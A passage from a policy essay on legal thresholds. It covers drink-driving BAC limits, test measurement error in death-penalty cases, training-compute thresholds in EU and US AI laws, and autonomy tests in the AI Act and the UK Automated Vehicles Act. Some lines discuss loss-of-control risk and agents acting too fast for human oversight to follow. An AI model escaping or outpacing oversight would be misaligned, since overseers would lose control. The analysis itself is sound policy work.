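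Later crash reports show that few of the drinking drivers had a BAC between the new limit and the old one. *Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) lists 849 crashes in 2023 with a driver who had been drinking. Of the 580 drivers with a recorded BAC, only 37 were between 0.05 and 0.079, while 511 were at 0.08 or above. If the law saved many lives, it must have done so mainly by changing the behaviour of people who would otherwise have driven well over either limit. The survey answers about sober rides suggest that this is possible.

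Scotland lowered its blood-alcohol limit in 2014, but researchers at the University of Glasgow, using England and Wales for comparison, found no fall in road accidents afterwards. Lowering a limit probably does more where drivers expect the police to enforce it.

### Just above and just below

Under a sharp cutoff, the law treats a driver at 0.079 very differently from one at 0.081. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used this difference to measure the effects of punishment in Washington State, where penalties begin at 0.08 and become harsher at 0.15. Drivers just above and just below the limit are practically the same kind of people, so if they behave differently afterwards, the likely cause is how the law treated them. Comparing everyone above 0.08 with everyone below it would be uninformative, because heavy drinkers differ from light drinkers in many ways. Hansen's method,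 called *regression discontinuity*, depends on the same fact as a sorites argument, that neighbours in the series hardly differ.

Being over the ordinary limit reduced repeat drunk driving by up to 2 percentage points, or 17 per cent. This implies that about 12 in 100 drivers just under the limit reoffended, compared with about 10 in 100 just over it. Being over the higher threshold reduced repeat drunk driving by about another percentage point, or 9 per cent.

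The result shows that punishing drivers at 0.081 achieves something, but it does little to justify setting the limit at 0.08. The study relied on the similarity between drivers just above and just below the limit, so a similar punishment would presumably have deterred the drivers at 0.079 too.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen argued that a limit of 0.05 would save relatively few lives. He thought penalties that rise steadily with BAC would better deter the people most likely to kill somebody. Kolber prefers smooth laws mainly because they treat offenders more justly, whereas Hansen's argument for them is that they might prevent more deaths.

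### Readings near the limit

So far we have assumed the police know the driver's BAC, but they have only a machine's reading. Two drivers near the legal limit may have BACs that differ by less than the machine's error.

A breath test adds further uncertainty. The machine used in Grand Rapids assumed that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies between people, and in one person over an evening. If a driver's ratio is 1,900, such a machine will show 0.080 when her blood contains about 0.072. Many legislatures have made the conversion legally irrelevant by defining an offence directly in terms of breath alcohol, although breath alcohol is a less direct measure of how well she can drive.

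In England and Wales, the legal limit for driving is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. A driver gives two samples at the police station, and only the lower reading counts. By long-standing practice, the police don't prosecute below 40 micrograms.

Some invented figures show what these precautions do. Suppose that a driver's true level is exactly 35 and that the machine's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that a single reading comes out above 35 is one in two, and the chance that both do is one in four. A reading of 40 is 2.5 standard deviations too high, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. The chance of two such readings is about 1 in 26,000. (This assumes that the two errors are independent. If the machine is badly calibrated, both readings will be too high, and taking the lower one helps much less.)

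One drawback is that a driver whose true level is 38 will usually go free. The allowance also creates a new cutoff as sharp as the old one, since the police release a driver at 39 and charge one at 40. The driver at 40 can no longer plausibly say that he was under the limit, but he can still say that he is hardly different from the driver at 39. The allowance therefore deals with doubt about the facts but doesn't answer the sorites argument.

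### Impaired under the limit

Numerical blood-alcohol limits are a fairly recent addition to drink-driving law. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains that being drunk in charge of a vehicle was an offence well before there were cars. That offence was hard to enforce, and it missed much of the problem because many drivers with a dangerous amount of alcohol in their blood are far from drunk. Scandinavian countries were early to make the amount of alcohol the offence. Under such a *per se* law, the prosecution only has to prove the driver's blood-alcohol level.

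Most places have kept a version of the older offence. In the United States, a driver at 0.06 can generally still be convicted of driving while impaired if the prosecution proves impairment by other evidence, such as swerving across lanes and failing to walk in a straight line. England and Wales have a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink or drugs. This older standard covers some impaired drivers who are under the numerical limit, while the rule allows anyone over the limit to be convicted without proof of impairment.

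Prosecutors can still charge an impaired driver who is below the limit, which reduces under-inclusion but not over-inclusion. An experienced driver who handles a car well at 0.09 cannot avoid conviction by proving it. This asymmetry is defensible, because arguing over each driver's tolerance for alcohol at trial would bring back the enforcement problems that led to a fixed limit. Allowing charges below the limit also makes its exact value matter less, since a reading of 0.079 does not guarantee that a driver goes free, but it gives officers back some of the discretion that a fixed limit removes.

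### A score of 70

Measurement errors near a legal threshold matter most when the consequence is death. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and largely left the states to decide how to identify them. Clinicians look for an intelligence test score of roughly 70 or below (the average is 100), serious difficulty with everyday tasks, and onset early in life. Florida refused to consider the rest of the evidence if a defendant had scored above 70, and Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for murder, had scored 71.

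In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the state. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the test's *standard error of measurement*, which is how much a person's score would typically vary if he could take the test many times without learning from it. For the usual tests it is about 2.5 points. A range of two standard errors either side of a score should contain the true score about 95 per cent of the time, so Hall's score of 71 meant that his true score was probably between 66 and 76. Florida had treated the 71 as final even though that range included scores on both sides of its cutoff.

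The Court required states to hear evidence about everyday functioning from a defendant whose score is within the test's margin of error, but it didn't object to the number 70 itself. The lead opinion in *Monschke* cited *Hall* when it gave Washington's judges discretion over young adults. The reasoning doesn't transfer very well, because the defendants' ages in *Monschke* were known. The problem there was that age is a poor proxy, whereas the test score in *Hall* was also measured imprecisely.

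Justice Alito's dissent pointed out that a state can reduce the error by counting several tests, which Florida allowed. *Hall* did not settle how courts should weigh several scores, and the question returned to the Court in *Hamm v. Smith*. Joseph Clifton Smith, on death row in Alabama, had scored between 72 and 78 on five tests (PBS, *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*). The lower courts thought his lowest score could reflect a true score below 70, considered his everyday functioning and ruled that Alabama could not execute him. Alabama argued that five scores above 70 should carry more weight than one.

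The statistics give Alabama some support. If Smith's true score was exactly 70 and the standard error was 2.5, one test would give 72 or more about 21 per cent of the time, but five independent tests would all do so only about once in 2,300 attempts. Subtracting the error from the lowest score is also odd, because the more often someone takes the test, the lower his lowest score is likely to be. However, the errors in a person's scores are not fully independent. If several tests compare him with outdated averages, for example, they will all overstate his score, and repeating them will not reveal the error. The score also measures only part of the disability, so even if Smith's true score were known to be 72, it would not show how well he copes with ordinary life.

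The Supreme Court took the case in 2025 and heard arguments that December, but it dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding the question. The ruling that spared Smith therefore stands. News From The States' *US Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate execution* reports that Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, noted that Alabama had not raised the question of multiple scores when the case first reached federal court. There were also two dissents. The Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider several scores together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*.

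### A rule for close results

A fair cutoff therefore needs more than a good position on the scale. Lawmakers have to know how large the instrument's error is, and they have to say in advance what officials should do with a result that falls within it. Britain's police deduct an allowance, and *Hall* sends the close cases to an individual hearing. A law can also require another test, provided that it explains how to combine the results. (A score for an AI system's agency would need the same treatment, and nobody could write the rule without first knowing the score's error.)

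The right remedy depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the police release a driver at 38 micrograms, they lose one prosecution and can stop him again next week, so a simple deduction is good enough. A deduction large enough to make wrongful executions very rare would also exempt many people without a disability, which is a reason to hold a hearing. The measurement error also has to be small compared with the range of reasonable limits. Police could not enforce any limit between 0.02 and 0.08 with an instrument that was routinely wrong by 0.05.

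## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Lawmakers regulating advanced AI have mostly looked for a numerical limit like the one in drink-driving law, and they have settled on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from data. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are sums and products of numbers with decimal points. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois have set their thresholds at 10^26.

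### Counting operations

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

The other way is to work from the model's design. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token, so

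training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold of 10^25. In principle a single multiplication can take a model over the threshold, so a sorites series in compute can have far smaller steps than one in grains of wheat.

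Nobody can count a model's training operations exactly, and Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard method for estimating them. They thought the details hardly mattered, since the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is true for most models, but if a developer's estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 operations, the choice of method could decide whether the model crosses a threshold of 10^25.

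Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which operations are counted. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (*pre-training*) and then improve it with smaller amounts of further training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first stage, because the second usually added about 1 per cent more computation and other companies often repeat it. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so the case for leaving out the second stage has weakened. The AI Act's recitals and the American state laws include both stages.

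### Why compute became the proxy

The main reason to use compute is that it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as *scaling laws*, between the compute used in training and a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at other tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them.

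Heim and Koessler's other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The calculation is inexpensive, and companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials who review the definitions in California's law must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are good reasons to choose a precise threshold and to measure compute, but they would support a threshold of 3 × 10^25 just as well as one of 10^26.

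Heim and Koessler also admit that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and every link is imperfect. Suppose that each correlation is 0.8 and that the errors at each link are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. (The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has a good figure for the last link.)

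### The lines as they stand

The European rule is a presumption, so it leaves room for exceptions. The AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a threshold still in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

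As Heim and Koessler explain, a provider can escape these duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The provider has to convince the Commission, so unresolved doubt counts against it. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the class after considering its size, training data, number of users and other features.

The Commission uses a much lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under its July 2025 guidelines, it looks for at least 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that this threshold is only indicative. A model below it can qualify if it is general enough, and a model above it can be excluded if its task is narrow, such as weather forecasting.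 The Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), so the threshold rose tenfold in a few months.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The law's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, class a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

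New York's RAISE Act reached the same two tests by amendment. The New York State Senate's original text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The amended version, *S. 8828*, drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and adopts California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

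Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027, with many duties starting a year later. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue tests and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, also uses the 10^26 compute threshold.

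| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | How the compute line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | New legislation, after yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Probably new legislation; yearly reports from 2028 may recommend it |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | New legislation; yearly reports from 2029 may recommend it |

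(New York's regulator can write rules to implement its Act, but the number itself is in the statute.)

The revenue test creates two tiers of duties. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify officials of critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Revenue is a sensible proxy for the ability to pay for these duties, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

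### Reasons for a power of ten

The European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a "handful of companies" were then developing. Heim and Koessler put the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold was at the bottom of that range. The American threshold of 10^26, set by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, was at the top. No developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024, so the order applied only to future models.

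In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. He multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $10 million for the European threshold and $104 million for the American one.

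California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly set both a compute test of 10^26 operations and a cost test of more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Companies at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53.

Once a number is in use, other lawmakers copy it. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Biden's order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but its number now appears in three state laws. The age of eighteen spread through American law in a similar way after Congress adopted it for conscription.

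These reasons support a line somewhere near the frontier of 2023 or 2024, to within a factor of a few, but they do not favour 10^25 over 8 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. The exact figure comes from counting in tens, and people who counted in eights might have chosen 8^28, which is about 1.9 × 10^25. The exact position of the lines is therefore arbitrary, but this is a minor fault, and a round number shared by several states has some benefit because a developer has to do the calculation only once.

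The width of the range is a bigger problem, because a tenfold difference in compute can determine whether a law covers dozens of models or two.

### How many models are above each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of an estimate of 3.4, which they trust more, and a historical rate of 6.3. They assume that 40 per cent of this compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90 per cent of training compute.

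| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, median | 165 | 81 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, 90% interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so even the counts for 2025 are estimates. If the number of models above 10^25 grows at a steady rate from 30 to the median forecast, it should be about 60 in October 2026. The same interpolation gives about nine models above 10^26. This roughly matches Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which puts the current number at "only a handful" and cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

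The forecast counts a different set of models from the one the AI Act will regulate. It includes models that developers may never offer in Europe and image generators that may not qualify as general-purpose, but it leaves out models that other companies modify. The data cover only "notable" models, so the medians are probably a little low.

Even so, Clark was probably right to predict that the EU would have to regulate more models than its lawmakers expected. The threshold was meant to cover the products of a handful of companies, but it may soon cover a hundred or more models, many of them far from the most advanced.

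Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used. A model would also drop below the threshold when somebody else trained a bigger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

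### Hooker's objection and the drift since 2024

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. New small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab she then led, made a similar case to policymakers. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant challenges but neglected the advantages of compute as a measure and how the laws use it.

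We can estimate how fast a fixed line goes out of date. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor *g* every year. A result that took 10^25 FLOP when the law began then takes, after *t* years,

10^25 / *g*^*t*

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The table uses yearly factors of 1.8, 3 and 6, the last of which is slightly above their interval.

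| Improvement per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the two-year column roughly describes the present. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to match a given model has since fallen by a factor almost as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. If it improves sixfold a year, by the summer of 2027 a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with less than 10^23, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

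The interval understates the uncertainty in these rates, because they come from tests of how well models predict text. The compute needed to help somebody build a weapon could fall faster or more slowly. But even at the lowest rate, the equivalent of 10^25 falls by a factor of three in two years. Drink-driving law doesn't have this problem, because alcohol affects drivers the same way now as it did in Grand Rapids in 1962.

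Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often do better when given more computation at this stage. Two customers can therefore get very different performance from the same model, depending on how much computation each uses, even though its training compute is the same for both.

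Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. But they doubted that such improvements would let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more compute. This seems about right so far. As far as outsiders can tell, the most capable models are still among those with the largest training runs, so a compute threshold covers them. But it misses more and more models that would have seemed formidable in 2024.

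### Which way to move the line

Whether the EU should raise or lower its training-compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower it, but compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which is a reason to raise it.

A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as those of 2024 should have fallen from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years of threefold annual improvement. One meant to catch only the most advanced models of the day should have risen to 1.6 × 10^26 over the same period, because the frontier grew fourfold each year. A threshold of 10^25 suited both purposes at the start, but two years later the thresholds they require differ by a factor of 144.

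The AI Act doesn't clearly settle whether its threshold should rise with the frontier. Heim and Koessler think the comparison with "the most advanced" models means that it should. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "initial threshold" that officials adjust over time, but also for thresholds that predict systemic risk. A model doesn't necessarily become less risky when a rival overtakes it, though its risk may fall if society has learned to cope with models of that kind.

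An arbitrarily placed compute threshold can be defended only for a limited time, because 10^25 can fall outside the range that the reasons for it support even if nobody changes it. The EU's revision power is the right kind of remedy, since the Commission can act without waiting for a new statute. In the American states, officials mostly make recommendations, which legislators may ignore. Frequent changes also make planning harder, because a developer preparing a training run for next year wants to know which rules will apply when it ends.

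### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, after which test results should determine what the developer has to do. Using a threshold this way doesn't imply that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is dangerous and one trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP is safe. Heim and Koessler compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

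This is a good answer to complaints about over-inclusion. A developer of a harmless model pays for some tests and, at least in Europe, can then ask for an exemption. The paperwork is probably affordable for a developer that has just spent $10 million on training. Premise 2 is an objection to a large difference in obligations, so it is also much weaker if crossing the line brings mainly notification and testing.

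But the European law does more than filter models, because its duties to reduce risks and protect the model apply from the start. Heim and Koessler conceded that this may go further than compute can justify. They hoped codes of practice would tie the heavier measures to test results.

The reply is much weaker against under-inclusion. A second stage of testing can correct the filter's false alarms, but it isn't applied to models the filter missed. The Commission's power to designate models below the line fills part of this gap if someone identifies such a model in time. California's definition includes no equivalent power, and the findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. New York's clause on distilled models, since dropped, would have covered some of them.

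Stopping just short of the line also sacrifices less performance than Heim and Koessler suggest. They say that a compute threshold is hard to evade because using less compute makes a model worse. Large cuts do have this effect, and a developer who planned to use 10^26 FLOP would lose a lot of performance by stopping at 10^25. But the model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example could stay under the European line by training on 16.6 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, and its users would hardly notice.

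### Compute and agency

Training compute does not measure agency. A model's agency profile depends on its tools and supervision, but its training compute is the same whether it answers questions in a chat window or works unsupervised for a week without having to ask a person for permission.

A trading program that buys and sells without approval may have needed only a tiny fraction of the 10^25 FLOP threshold to train, while a model far above it may only draft text for people to check. Training compute is probably related to planning ability, because larger training runs tend to produce models that can handle longer and harder tasks. But a legislature that wanted to require audits for AI that acts on its own would need to know who supervises a system and what it has permission to do, and training compute doesn't indicate either.

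## Autonomy and agency as triggers in AI law and proposals

Several laws already mention autonomy, but most attach few consequences to it. The clearest exception is a British statute about cars, which researchers have proposed as a model for AI agents.

### "Varying levels of autonomy"

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

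The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) rule out a level of zero autonomy, which "varying levels" could literally include. They rely on one of the Act's recitals, under which a system needs "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A system that needs someone to type an input still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled or exactly specified.

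So the definition requires some autonomy, but very little. ChatGPT has enough, although Dung used it as an example of a system that does nothing until prompted. Even a pocket calculator seems to have enough, since someone who types in 4,817 × 36 doesn't specify the answer. Calculators fall outside the Act because they don't meet the other requirement, the ability to infer. The definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and sales charts.

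The ability to infer is quite different from agency. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system under the guidelines. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula is not, because it applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data. Dung's test gives almost the reverse result, since chess engines are minimally goal-directed and a spam filter is a doubtful case at best. (The strongest chess engines now use trained neural networks, so they would probably count as AI systems too.)

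The boundary is also vague. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's is outside the definition, while complex forecasting systems can be inside it. A developer could start with the average, give recent days slightly more weight, add air pressure, and continue by small steps to a modern forecasting model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, but they give no cutoff and call for each system to be assessed individually. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary, says the guidelines "muddy the waters further". They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

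This boundary matters little to most developers, since the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. Autonomy matters again when the Commission considers whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use among the factors, but sets no minimum for either.

### AI agents under the AI Act

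In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the Act applies to systems that pursue complex goals with "only limited or intermittent human oversight". They conclude that most such agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily *high-risk*. Most of the Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

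Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends on what it is for, so a system with very little autonomy can qualify. Employment is one of the eight listed areas, so a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review is high-risk. If the employer starts using it to reject applicants automatically, its outputs change from recommendations to decisions, but its classification stays the same. The trading program from the earlier examples buys and sells without anybody's approval, but trading is not one of the eight areas. Human involvement still has some effect on classification, because the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

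General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users can give them almost any task. It was unclear whether a developer could avoid the high-risk category by describing its agent's intended use narrowly. Draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

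One of those duties is to make human oversight possible. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, override its outputs and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow, and that some of its actions can't be reversed. For example, stopping an agent doesn't undo a payment it has already made. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

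They also find a gap between the two companies' duties. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, but they argue that the Act doesn't require the deployer to carry out the specified measures. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because deployers have to follow the provider's instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complicated oversight.

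Their opening example shows why an agent is hard to assess in advance. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, and the machine lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better there. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, so testing it only at Anthropic would have badly misled an assessor.

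The Act also regulates the models that agents run on. A voluntary code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, and calls for testing models with tools attached. But developers can't foresee every set of tools that other companies will connect to their models. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act treats AI systems as products with clear boundaries and stable risks, which agents often lack.

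### A yes-or-no test for cars

Engineers commonly describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, published by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At level 4 it needs no such person within the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* doesn't use these numbers. It sets a single "self-driving test", which a vehicle either satisfies or doesn't:

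1. The maker must intend one of the vehicle's features to let it travel autonomously.
2. The vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally by means of that feature.

A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". However well a car steers itself, it does not travel autonomously if the driver has to watch the road.

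This line falls where the person's job changes, which is a larger step than letting a machine run for one more second. There are still borderline cases, such as a passenger who glances up every half minute and might grab the wheel. But the maker's intention settles many of them, because it determines whether anyone is supposed to be watching.

The second part contains a more obvious continuum. The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but gives no figure for either. Instead, the government must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

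The UK government consulted on draft safety principles for automated vehicles between June and September 2026. The ten principles include responding to hazards proactively and adapting to road and weather conditions, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. The draft describes driving behaviours instead of setting numerical targets, so it in effect uses a standard for the hardest part of the test. The trade association techUK welcomed this choice but asked for more guidance on what the principles mean, in its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

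The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test before anyone uses the vehicle as self-driving. The authorization covers particular features in particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets in snow. It takes effect when officials enter it in a public register. After that, a court doesn't have to decide how autonomous the car is, only whether the feature was authorized and switched on. The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorization if the vehicle commits even one traffic infraction.

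While an authorized feature is driving, a person in a position to take control becomes the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds or runs a red light, she commits no offence. She can still be guilty of offences that don't arise from the way the car drives, and she remains responsible for unpaid tolls. If prosecutors charge her over the driving, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

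The vehicle must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Regulators can impose sanctions on this company after an infraction. An earlier Act, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The user's immunity also has a cutoff in time. If the car issues a "transition demand" for her to take over, she stays immune until the transition period ends. The Act doesn't specify the length of this period and requires only that it be long enough. If it were ten seconds, she would be immune after 9.9 seconds and potentially liable after 10.1. But the car must also cope safely if she fails to respond, and she keeps her immunity if the offence results from its failure to do so, which makes the cutoff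 much less harsh.

Vehicles that don't need anyone ready to take over fall under separate rules, which require a licensed operator to oversee the journey. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares this mode to SAE levels 4 and 5, and the user-in-charge mode to level 3. It is a crime to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has an authorized feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies.

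The Act shows how to write a yes-or-no test over a scale of automation, but the scheme is untried, so there is no evidence yet of how well the test works. The minister can't authorize any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles, and the government aims for full implementation in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

The scheme also restricts marketing terms. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) announced regulations that reserve "autonomous", "self-driving", "driverless" and similar terms for vehicles officially authorized or listed as able to drive themselves. The restriction on "autonomous" applies only to descriptions of the whole vehicle or its overall driving ability, so a manufacturer can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". A company that misuses a reserved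 term may be committing a crime, even if its engineers sincerely think the term is accurate.

### From cars to AI agents

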